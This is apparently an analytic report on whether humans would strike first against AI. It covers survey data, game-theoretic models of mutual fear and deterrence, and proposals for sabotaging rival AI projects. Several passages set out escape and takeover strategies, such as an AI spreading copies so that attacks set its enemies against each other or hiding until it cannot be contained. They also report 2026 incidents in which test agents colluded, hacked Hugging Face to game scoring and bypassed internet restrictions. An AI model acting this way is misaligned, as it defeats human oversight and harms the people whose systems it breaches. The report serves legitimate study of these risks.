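Fincher and colleagues objected that a broader kind of dehumanisation might contribute to moral violence. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defended their narrow definition as a strength. The more serious difficulty for AI is that dehumanisation has an effect only once people stop crediting other humans with minds, and they may never have credited an AI with one.

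Many Americans are undecided about this. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults. Asked whether sentient AIs already exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were unsure. Only 25% thought sentient AI was impossible. On average, respondents rated AIs' mental capacities, such as thinking and having feelings, at about 46 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most people therefore do not firmly believe that AIs can feel, but fewer than half rule it out, so their moral restraint towards AI is probably weak rather than absent.

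### When a mind makes an AI more frightening

Crediting an AI with a mind could also make people more likely to attack it, because something with a mind can have plans of its own. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, in which 2,702 people read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. In the first experiment, some people read that Corion could switch itself on and set its own goals, and that it had once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. Others read that it could do nothing independently. The first group rated AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

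The second experiment varied whether Corion could feel. In one version it felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room, and in the other it felt nothing. Readers of the first version rated AI as more harmful, again by about half a point. Across all four experiments, however, sentience raised the sense of threat less than autonomy did, but raised moral concern more.

These results suggest that humans would be readiest to attack an AI that they thought had plans but no feelings, because it would seem dangerous and harming it would not seem wrong. But people may find it hard to see an AI as autonomous without also thinking it can feel. Readers who learned only that Corion was autonomous rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale, and they became more concerned about how people treat AI. An AI that seems independent enough to frighten people may therefore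 also gain some moral protection.

Feeling threatened did not always change what people wanted governments to do. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as autonomous had no effect on support for banning advanced kinds of AI, and that describing one as sentient had an inconsistent effect. In the Sentience Institute's national survey, support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. People could support such a ban because they fear sentient AIs or because they do not want to create something that can suffer, so their support is a poor measure of hostility.

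AI researchers do not seem to turn against a system simply because they think it has experiences. In a survey experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers imagined working at a company and coming to believe that its largest model was having experiences. About 20% opposed the project when the question did not mention safeguards, 18% when the company had safeguards, and 56% when it had none.

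### The belief that AI's gain is our loss

People with a zero-sum view believe that one group's gains tend to come at the expense of others. This belief alone does not make war attractive. In Fearon's example, two people dividing $100 are in a zero-sum contest, yet both prefer a split to a costly fight.

The gains from peace shrink if humans care more about how far ahead of the AI they are than about how much they have. Suppose they have a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. If they care only about how much they receive, they will accept any share of at least 56%, and the AI will concede up to 76%. If they care only about their lead over the AI, they will refuse any share below 66%, because war gives them an average lead of 32 percentage points. This halves the range of shares that both sides would accept. If the AI also cared only about the difference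 between them, the range would shrink to exactly 66%, and neither side would gain anything by avoiding war.

A zero-sum belief could also lead humans to act earlier. People who expect the benefits of AI to come at their own expense have less to lose by halting its development. They might support a halt while passing a law would still be enough to achieve it, and the belief would then prevent a war with a stronger AI instead of causing one.

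In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,400 US residents about their politics and four generations of family history to study where this outlook comes from. People with a more zero-sum outlook tended to favour both government redistribution and tighter immigration rules, so the outlook isn't confined to one party. The study traced it partly to experience. People whose families had risen economically or immigrated to the United States were generally less zero-sum, while descendants of enslaved people were more so. The American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026) adds that younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones, which the researchers attribute to differences in economic growth during their childhoods.

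These are beliefs about other people, and it is a guess that they extend to AI. If they do, AI that raised most people's incomes might weaken them, and AI that lowered wages while its owners grew rich would probably strengthen them. But an outlook that people form in childhood or inherit from their families may change too slowly for this to matter much in a transition of only ten years.

Psychologists have looked more directly at robots as rivals. In 2017, Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck showed people a video of robots and told some of them that the robots could disregard human commands. Those people saw robots as a greater threat to human jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and uniqueness, and were more opposed to robotics research. The newer Corion experiments also found that autonomy makes AI seem more threatening, but found no effect on support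 for bans. The two studies asked about different policies, so both results could be right.

A threat to identity is harder to settle by bargaining than a threat to jobs. An AI that took over most human work could in principle compensate people with money, but it could not easily compensate them for no longer being the most capable beings on Earth.

A zero-sum belief may also be accurate. If a misaligned AI wanted as much computing power as it could get, every power station left to humans would be a loss to it. Correcting people's supposed bias would then make them underestimate the conflict. Even so, a war that destroyed power stations would hurt both sides, so a deal could be better for both than fighting. The contest would be completely zero-sum only if the AI had nothing to lose in a war, or if harming humans was one of its goals.

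### Decline without recovery

The future after a peaceful settlement looks worthless to humans who fear permanent inferiority. In the earlier examples, each side valued next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. All later years make up 90% of the total value, while the next five years make up about 37%. A permanent loss of power therefore threatens more than twice as much value as an equally deep five-year setback.

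Dale Copeland made this kind of fear central to his explanation of major wars in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argued that the strongest military power usually starts them, when its leaders believe that its decline will be deep and irreversible. He distinguished military power from economic power and from potential power, such as population and natural resources, which a state can later turn into military strength. A state that leads in military power but is behind in economic and potential power has the most to fear, because it expects a deep decline and has few resources for a recovery. Copeland thought that Germany was in this position in 1914, with an excellent army but far fewer people and far less land than Russia.

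Humans facing a rising AI could be in a similar position. They would still control the armies and factories, but an AI that could copy and improve itself might have far more potential power than any human population. Better schools or higher birth rates would not close such a gap. Humans might close it by building other AIs they could trust, and those who thought they could do this would have less reason to attack.

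Copeland also thought the number of great powers matters. When there are several, a declining state needs a large military lead before it will risk a major war, because it may have to fight more than one rival. When there are only two, it may attack even if it is only as strong as its rival. A united humanity facing a single AI would resemble the two-power case. Human governments that distrust each other are closer to the case with several powers, since a country that exhausted itself attacking an AI would be weaker afterwards against its neighbours.

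The record of other declining powers suggests that they don't usually attack. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, in *Graceful Decline?* (2011), examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank. Between 11 and 15 of these powers cut back their commitments, depending on how strictly one counts. Six of the 15 later recovered their rank. Copeland could reply that a power with a reasonable hope of recovery doesn't see its decline as irreversible. Humans might not have that hope once a superintelligence had overtaken them.

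People tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss, which is another reason to worry about leaders who expect one. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. Four fifths took the sure gain. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the study in 19 countries in 2020 and found the same pattern, though it was often weaker. Leaders who think decline is certain might accept a war with poor odds because it gives them some chance of losing nothing.

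The same research gives two reasons to be cautious about this prediction. First, people judge losses against a reference point, usually what they have now, which can shift. A public that got used to AI running one service after another might never feel it had suffered a single large loss. Second, people tend to avoid risk when a loss is unlikely, which is why they buy insurance. A government that thought an AI takeover was improbable might therefore pay for inspections and safeguards, and gamble on an attack only if it came to think a takeover was almost inevitable.

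Leaders who fear decline may also gamble on building AI rather than attacking it. A government that expects to fall permanently behind another country could rush to build a more powerful AI, even if it doubted that it could control the AI. Fear of falling behind other humans could then speed up the shift in power towards AI.

Fear of permanent inferiority is tied much more closely to the transition than the other two perceptions are. People can see AI as a non-person, or its gains as their losses, at any time. But the prospect of inferiority gives humans a reason to attack only while they still have something to preserve. Once they are far weaker and expect to stay that way, they may resent this, but waiting no longer makes their position worse.

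### Whether the fear is a prejudice

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is hostility to outsiders. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he describes "othering" as trying to present a united front against a group by refusing to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with it. People do this when they expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate, but he thinks that in recent centuries they have usually done better by trading with their enemies. Hanson accepts that AIs could revolt if humans enslaved them, and that such a revolt could be very destructive. He thinks the main danger is humans denying AIs their freedom out of fear. If he is right, that fear could help cause a war.

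Hanson had already argued, in the blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, that most people would dislike the distant future even without AI. Human cultures have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, and he expects that rate to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon be more powerful than us and have values we dislike. He thinks people fear AI more than these descendants because they presume that other humans will still share their values. In his view, they can't explain why. One reader objected that he and his friends welcome new technology in general, but worry about AI because it could drive humans extinct.

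Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replies that some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob differs from other people in that he likes to murder, it is reasonable to worry about him becoming powerful. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and others who share Yudkowsky's fears don't object to AI minds because they are made of silicon, and are generally willing to care about an AI's welfare if it can be happy.

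Hanson would reply to the Bob example that AIs are unlikely to resemble Bob. He expects developers to design AIs to think roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs, and laws to restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer an AI's values from its behavior at work. He also doubts that laws would still protect humans if AIs held most of the physical power. Hanson's argument therefore seems stronger for AIs that humans can still punish than for the later AIs that people fear most.

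A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that Hanson also rejects the idea that AIs would naturally unite against humans. Clever people could join forces to defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. If AIs are similarly divided, humans who attack them all as a single enemy might cause them to unite. Another commenter replied that AIs without shared loyalties could be just as dangerous if few of them were reliably on the human side.

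Hanson's claim about prejudice is hard to test, but some evidence exists on how people justify their views. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and in what they thought would cause what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

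These results count somewhat against Hanson, because we might expect people who simply disliked outsiders to differ more in their values. But Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons speakers gave in public, and hostility to AI could influence people's forecasts without their noticing. Forecasts are easier to correct than dislikes, so if fear of AI rests mostly on forecasts, years of safe behaviour could reduce it and a serious incident could increase it.

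### From survey answers to government decisions

Breaking an imaginary thumb for money is very different from ordering an attack on data centres, a decision for which leaders have advisers and intelligence reports and expect to answer for the consequences. The survey results may also depend on who took part. When Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, nine points lower than in the nationally representative sample. The Prolific users also felt less threatened by AI. Participants in the Corion experiments also came from Prolific, so the effects may differ in size among the wider public.

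Political leaders are susceptible to the same influences. Joshua Kertzer (2022) reviewed 162 pairs of experimental results comparing political elites with the public, and concluded that researchers had exaggerated the differences between the two groups. Very little of this work concerns AI as an opponent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public, but it is about whether people rely too much or too little on automated advice. An officer who trusts an AI's advice might still favour attacking a hostile AI.

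An experiment on nuclear programmes is closer to the decision governments would face. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) asked British and American adults whether they would support a preventive strike on a country developing nuclear weapons. Support was more than ten percentage points lower if the country was a democracy, mainly because people felt less threatened by a democracy and thought it more immoral to attack one. The likely costs of the strike explained much less of the difference. Public support for preventive attacks can therefore depend on what people think of the target, even when its weapons are the same. For the same reasons, people would probably be less reluctant to attack an AI without voters or obvious victims than to attack an autocracy.

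Of the three perceptions, zero-sum beliefs have the weakest support. German and Japanese leaders expressed fear of lasting decline before they went to war, though historians dispute how much it mattered. American officials' reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union included moral objections, which suggests that moral restraint can affect a government's decision and that its absence might too. Chinoy and colleagues connect zero-sum beliefs with views on domestic policy and immigration, which are very different from a decision to start a war.

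Governments can also correct a mistaken fear if they have time, as American officials did by studying the Chinese bomb. They could study an AI in a similar way if its power were growing over several years. If they had only hours to decide, they would have to rely on what they already believed about it.

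## First strikes by humans as a separate danger

An AI takeover requires an AI that has goals in conflict with ours and the ability to act on them, but a human first strike only requires people with the means to attack to believe that an AI is dangerous or soon will be. They can believe this about a harmless AI. If developers learned to build AIs that never sought power, takeovers would become unlikely, but a frightened government would hold back only if it could tell that the developers had succeeded.

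A mistaken strike doesn't always start a war. Some AIs might accept being shut down, because their developers trained them to or because they cared little about surviving. A strike on such an AI would destroy something valuable and perhaps harm people nearby, but the AI wouldn't fight back. War is more likely with an AI that would leave humans alone if they left it alone, but would defend itself if they didn't. For example, an AI that wanted only to finish a long piece of mathematical research would have no reason to attack humans unless it expected them to stop it.

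If a superintelligence expected humans to attack it out of fear, it might attack first. It could expect this without detecting preparations for a particular strike. Developers train language models on public text, which includes proposals for disabling dangerous AIs, so a future AI would probably know what humans had considered doing to it.

### Whose AI is the target?

A developer can switch off its own model, delete copies of it or cut off its internet access without anyone's permission. This would start a war only if the AI could fight back and did.

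An AI that has escaped its owner's control may have copies running on computers that belong to hospitals, universities or foreign governments. Attacking it means disabling other people's machines, perhaps by force and in other countries. Such an attack is the most likely way for humans to start a war with an AI itself.

A government might instead attack another state's AI project because it fears what its rival will do with the AI, or that the rival will lose control of it. That would be a war among humans, but it could make a later war with an AI more likely.

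The last two cases can be hard to tell apart. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre because an escaped AI was running there, Americans might see this as an attack on the AI, while China would probably see it as an attack on China. An AI that understood this could place copies of itself where an attempt to destroy them would cause conflict between its enemies.

### A game of mutual fear

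In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may fire in self-defence because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to.

A payoff table shows how this could happen between humans and an AI. The rows are the humans' choices and the columns are the AI's. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's, and higher numbers are better.

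| | AI refrains | AI strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans refrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Humans strike | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For example, if the humans strike and the AI refrains, the result is the bottom left cell, where the humans get 3 and the AI gets nothing. Both sides do best if neither strikes, so even a successful surprise attack leaves the attacker worse off than peace. The payoffs are those in Goldstein's game about limits on violence, multiplied by ten, but here the sides are choosing whether to start a war at all.

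If humans are sure that the AI will refrain, they do better to refrain too, because refraining gives them 4 and striking gives them 3. If they are sure that it will strike, they do better to strike too, because striking gives them 1 and refraining gives them 0. (In a prisoner's dilemma, striking would be better whatever the other side did.) Either peace or war can therefore be stable, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

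Suppose the humans think the AI will strike with probability *q*. Refraining is worth 4(1−*q*) to them on average, and striking is worth 3(1−*q*) + *q*, so striking is better if *q* is more than one half. The same is true for the AI. A war can therefore start even if neither side wants anything the other has.

The more a surprise attack would hurt the victim, the less fear it takes for a side to strike first. If the victim got −10 instead of 0, each side would strike once it put the chance of being attacked above about 8%. If the victim could absorb the first blow and still get 0.9, almost as much as if it had struck too, it would hold back until the chance was above about 91%. An AI with backup copies that humans couldn't find might be nearly this resilient, so it could wait. Humans would be safer waiting if their hospitals and power grids could run without AI.

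Neither side is likely to know the other's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström showed how a small chance of facing a determined aggressor can make even peaceful sides aggressive. To illustrate this with the game, suppose each side knows its own payoff from striking alone, but knows only that the other's is between 3.1 and 4.1, with every value equally likely. There is a 10% chance that the other's payoff is above 4, in which case it strikes whatever it expects its opponent to do. Each side therefore faces at least a 10% chance of attack, which is enough to make it strike if its own payoff is above about 3.9. That raises the chance of attack to 21%, which leads sides with even lower payoffs to strike. The chance then rises to 37%, to 68% and finally to 100%.

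Fear doesn't always spread this far. If the payoff from striking alone could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.3, one side in ten would still be a determined aggressor, but the chance of attack would settle at about 17%. Most sides would then lose so much by breaking the peace that a little fear wouldn't change their minds. Fear is dangerous when most possible opponents are already close to striking.

Both sides are most likely to have a useful first strike during the transition, which gives some support to the view that the risk of war peaks then. But the game doesn't require a shifting balance of power. If humans and AI settled into a roughly equal balance in which a surprise attack still brought a large advantage, mutual fear could last indefinitely.

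### Acting on a false alarm

Humans also have to consider that a strike might fail. Suppose that a later attack by the AI would do them 100 units of harm and that a strike now would do them 10, mainly by damaging networks that people use. If the strike fails, the AI fights back and does them another 80.

If a strike has a 60% chance of success, its expected loss is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. The expected loss from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance of a later attack, so striking has the lower expected loss if that chance is above 42%. If the strike has only a 20% chance of success, its expected loss rises to 74, and the chance of a later attack must be above 74% for striking to be the better choice.

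Even well-informed humans who followed this rule would often attack harmless AIs. Suppose humans strike in 100 separate cases, each time correctly estimating a 42% chance of a later attack and having a 60% chance of success. In 58 of these cases, the AI would never have attacked. About 40 of the strikes would fail and start wars, about 23 of them with AIs that would have stayed peaceful. Waiting would have led to 42 attacks, so striking barely changes the number of conflicts, but wars that might have come years later, or never, start immediately. Human strikes could therefore produce a peak in wars during the transition even if AIs would have caused none.

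The example makes hopeless strikes look better than they are. Humans lose 90 in total if a strike fails, which is less than the 100 they lose in an AI attack, so if they were nearly certain of an attack, they would strike even with no chance of success. A more realistic assumption is that when a strike fails against an AI that was going to attack anyway, humans lose the full 100 rather than 80, on top of the 10 they lose by striking at all. The thresholds then rise from 42% to 46% and from 74% to 88%, and a strike with no chance of success is never worthwhile.

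Reaching even the lowest of these thresholds would take strong evidence. Suppose one in twenty powerful AIs is planning an attack, and a monitoring system raises the alarm for 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. After one alarm, the chance that the AI is planning an attack is only about 32%. A second, independent alarm raises it to 81%, which would justify a strike that has a 60% chance of success. But if both monitors misread the same innocent behaviour, the second alarm adds little evidence.

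In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American first strike to involve many more missiles. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the warning. Petrov could check the warning against what he knew about nuclear strategy, but an officer watching an AI would have much less idea of what a real attack should look like. If the officer's superiors also thought that the AI had no mind, they might see little harm in destroying it by mistake.

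### What could humans use against an escaped AI?

A 60% chance of success may be too optimistic for an AI that has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme responses to such an AI for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. One was to set off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The others were to shut down the global internet and to use specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. In principle, a single country could attempt any of these at short notice.

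None of the three appears reliable. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study found great uncertainty, severe side effects and major practical obstacles for each. Vermeer told Vox that when people discuss dangerous AI, they "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres rather than on one computer, according to Vox's article.

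If an attack by the AI would do 100 units of harm, shutting down the internet would also do much more than 10. If the strike itself did 40 and had a 20% chance of success, the average harm would be 104, and humans would do better to wait even if they were certain of an attack. This assumes they know how poor their options are. Leaders who overestimated a weapon's chance of working might use it when they should not.

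A study like Vermeer's could discourage a desperate strike on an AI that has already spread. It also gives humans a stronger reason to act before the AI spreads, when they may have less evidence that it is dangerous. Using AI tools has a further difficulty, because humans would need to trust one set of AIs to defeat another.

RAND also ran an exercise on a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to work out what the attack meant for national security and advise the president. A human response to the AI's attack would not be a first strike. But a real council might not know at first whether the agents were acting for themselves or for a foreign government, and a wrong guess could lead it to attack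 a state that had done nothing.

### Attacks on a rival state's AI

Much of the writing about strikes on AI concerns attacks on rival states' projects, and therefore wars among humans. The best-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), argues that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project by hacking it or, in extreme cases, bombing its data centres. The rivals would have a motive whether the state kept control of its AI or lost it, because either could threaten their survival. States that expected sabotage would not try to dominate. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

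Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this form of deterrence already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that states say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They would also have no clear point at which to attack, and intelligence about the other's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. He adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate and this proposal depends on each being ready to attack first. In the game of mutual fear,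 constant preparations for sabotage give both sides more reason to expect a surprise attack, whereas a secure ability to retaliate makes one less tempting.

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He knows that these promises would not be enough by themselves, so the United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and make its computer systems and wider society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend greater resilience, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

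Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields. If so, power would shift in small steps, and states would have less reason for preventive war. He accepts that leaders might still act dangerously if they believed in a sudden breakthrough, or if one occurred. His disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore partly about how fast AI will develop.

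States might also have less to fear from losing the race than Hendrycks and colleagues think. Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that even a state with far better AI could not be confident of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons, because thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together at the first attempt against submarines, mobile launchers and decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle bombs into the country. North Korea is small and poor, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Like the declining Soviet Union, a nuclear state that came second in AI would therefore have little reason to start a preventive war.

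Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is less likely than one that grows out of mutual fear during a crisis. He also warns against assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately, by force if necessary. A government that took the most extreme predictions literally might still reason this way.

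Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that act for themselves. His argument is much weaker for them, because nuclear weapons deter governments by threatening their cities, and an AI may have none. Humans could threaten the power stations that keep an AI running, but humans need those stations too.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which part of the transition is most dangerous. Kreps argues that it is the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She thinks fast and fairly open development could be safer than slow and secret work, and that AGI might eventually help leaders predict how their rivals will react. Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted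 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Faster development would give states less time to start a war, but would also make power shift more quickly. Halving the length of the transition reduces the total risk only if the yearly chance of war less than doubles. Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to see such things as test results and the scale of a rival's computing. Without that information, faster development would only leave leaders less time to correct their mistakes.

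Secret sabotage needs much less justification than a bombing campaign. Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that some attacks on AI could be so cheap that a low chance of success would not deter anyone. In the more realistic version of the false-alarm example, suppose that a state loses 1 by attempting sabotage and only another 5 if it fails against a harmless project. Sabotage with a 20% chance of success would then be worthwhile if the chance of a later attack were above about 21%, compared with 88% for the strike considered earlier. States might therefore often sabotage each other's projects on fairly weak suspicions, and one of those operations could lead to open war.

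Burdette and Demelash think a war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would already know how large its advantage was and could use it in the attack, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to rely on a forecast. In the usual story, a state attacks because it is already behind and afraid. This is almost the reverse, although the leading state would also be acting out of fear, in its case of losing its advantage.

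The risk of a first strike depends heavily on whether leaders believe the forecasts about AI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing another version of the same study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Warning leaders about AI could help them prepare for it, but could also give them a reason to attack. According to Rendall and colleagues, leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control of AI.

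Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a state might do so again to prevent a decisive loss of power. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China, and an AI race would add to the tension there.

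American strategists have started to discuss such attacks openly. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, said American agencies should begin working out what intelligence would justify military strikes on Chinese data centres. His remarks come from a South China Morning Post report quoted in *Look who wants to start another war!* by the blogger ludditus. He was talking about preparing for an extreme situation, not recommending an attack now. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the idea as widely criticised.

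Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during a war with the United States that was not about AI. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest new data centre sites to become important military targets. If attacks on them become an ordinary part of war, a government worried about the AI inside a data centre may be less reluctant to bomb it.

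A war between states over AI could delay a war between humans and AI by destroying the computers that AI needs, but it could also make one more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a peacetime race could encourage developers to loosen the restraints on their systems. A government losing a war would have a stronger reason to do so, and might hand military decisions to an AI that it would not have trusted in peacetime.

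### How humans responded in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

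METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules to obtain rewards.

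OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 20 September another agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Anthropic had found that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. It paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

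Some AI leaders also called for slower development. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed with the need for pacing. President Trump disagreed, and Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report in which he said that a smart president was all it took to keep AI under control.

In these cases the companies were acting against their own models and had no need for force, so the cases are weak evidence of whether humans would attack an AI they couldn't switch off. Suppose that containing a model means a loss of 1 and works 99% of the time, while the other losses in the false-alarm example stay the same. Containment is worthwhile if the chance of a later attack is above about 2%, so a company doesn't have to be very frightened to act. Once an AI had escaped, the same people might do nothing because their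 options were so poor, or might attempt something much more destructive if they were frightened enough.

The pauses show that developers can notice a problem and act while they still have control, which supports the objection that humans might stop a dangerous AI long before a war became possible. But OpenAI planned to resume training once it had better safeguards, and a temporary pause only delays a shift in power. The companies also acted after their agents had caused trouble, so the pauses are weak evidence that humans would halt an AI merely because they expected it to become dangerous.

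OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the probable attackers. If the target had been a military network, a government might have spent that week suspecting a foreign state. METR's explanation of the agents' motives came more than a month later. Seven hundred AIs cooperating in an attack could easily have looked like the start of a rebellion, and a government that had to respond within hours would not have had METR's findings.

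Future AIs will probably learn about these events from their training data. An AI that wants to be left alone might conclude that humans respond to a serious incident with containment and temporary pauses, which would give it less reason to attack them first. A misaligned AI might learn to avoid detection until humans could no longer contain it.

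## Whether a settled period would be more peaceful

The balance of power between humans and AI could settle in three ways. Each side might remain able to do the other serious harm, as the United States and the Soviet Union could. Humans and AIs might come to depend on each other through trade, under laws that protect both. Or AI might become so strong that humans could no longer fight it. War could become less likely in all three cases, but humans would do much better in some than in others.

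### Two sides with no reason to hold back

Salib and Goldstein model a conflict between humans and a misaligned AI of moderate power. Each side either attacks, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leaves the other alone. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI refrains | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans refrain | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
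| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

A lone attacker gets 5,000 because it can take the resources its victim would have used. If both attack, they destroy most of what they are fighting over.

If the AI refrains, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by refraining. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by refraining. Humans therefore do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had in peace. Each side would attack even if it were sure that the other would refrain, whereas in the earlier game of mutual fear that assurance would be enough to make it refrain too.

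Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also count shutting down or retraining an AI as a human attack, so many of the conflicts in their model would be too small or too short to be wars.

Nothing in the model changes over time, so it can explain why humans would fight an AI with moderate power, but not when they would. The claim that war is more likely during the transition also assumes that AI's power moves into the moderate range and then out of it. If AI stopped improving while still in that range, both sides would have the same reason to attack in the settled period as they had during the transition.

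### Peace through retaliation

Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs could eventually be like superpowers, for which a serious conflict is too destructive to contemplate. If the victim of an attack could always hit back hard enough to cut the attacker's payoff from 5,000 to 2,500, each side would do better not to attack as long as it thought the chance of being attacked was below one third.

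For peace to last, both sides need to be able to retaliate. If only humans could, they would still gain by attacking the AI, and an AI that expected this would attack too.

Humans could make war less attractive to an AI even if they couldn't win it. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a "dead hand", a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI seized power. Humans would lose less than the AI, because most everyday computing runs on other hardware. An AI with a 95% chance of winning a war that destroys 5% of what it wants can expect to get about 90% by fighting, so it has little reason to accept a deal that leaves humans more than 10%. If the dead hand raised the destruction to 40%, the AI could expect only 57% from fighting, and it could gain from a deal that left humans as much as 43%.

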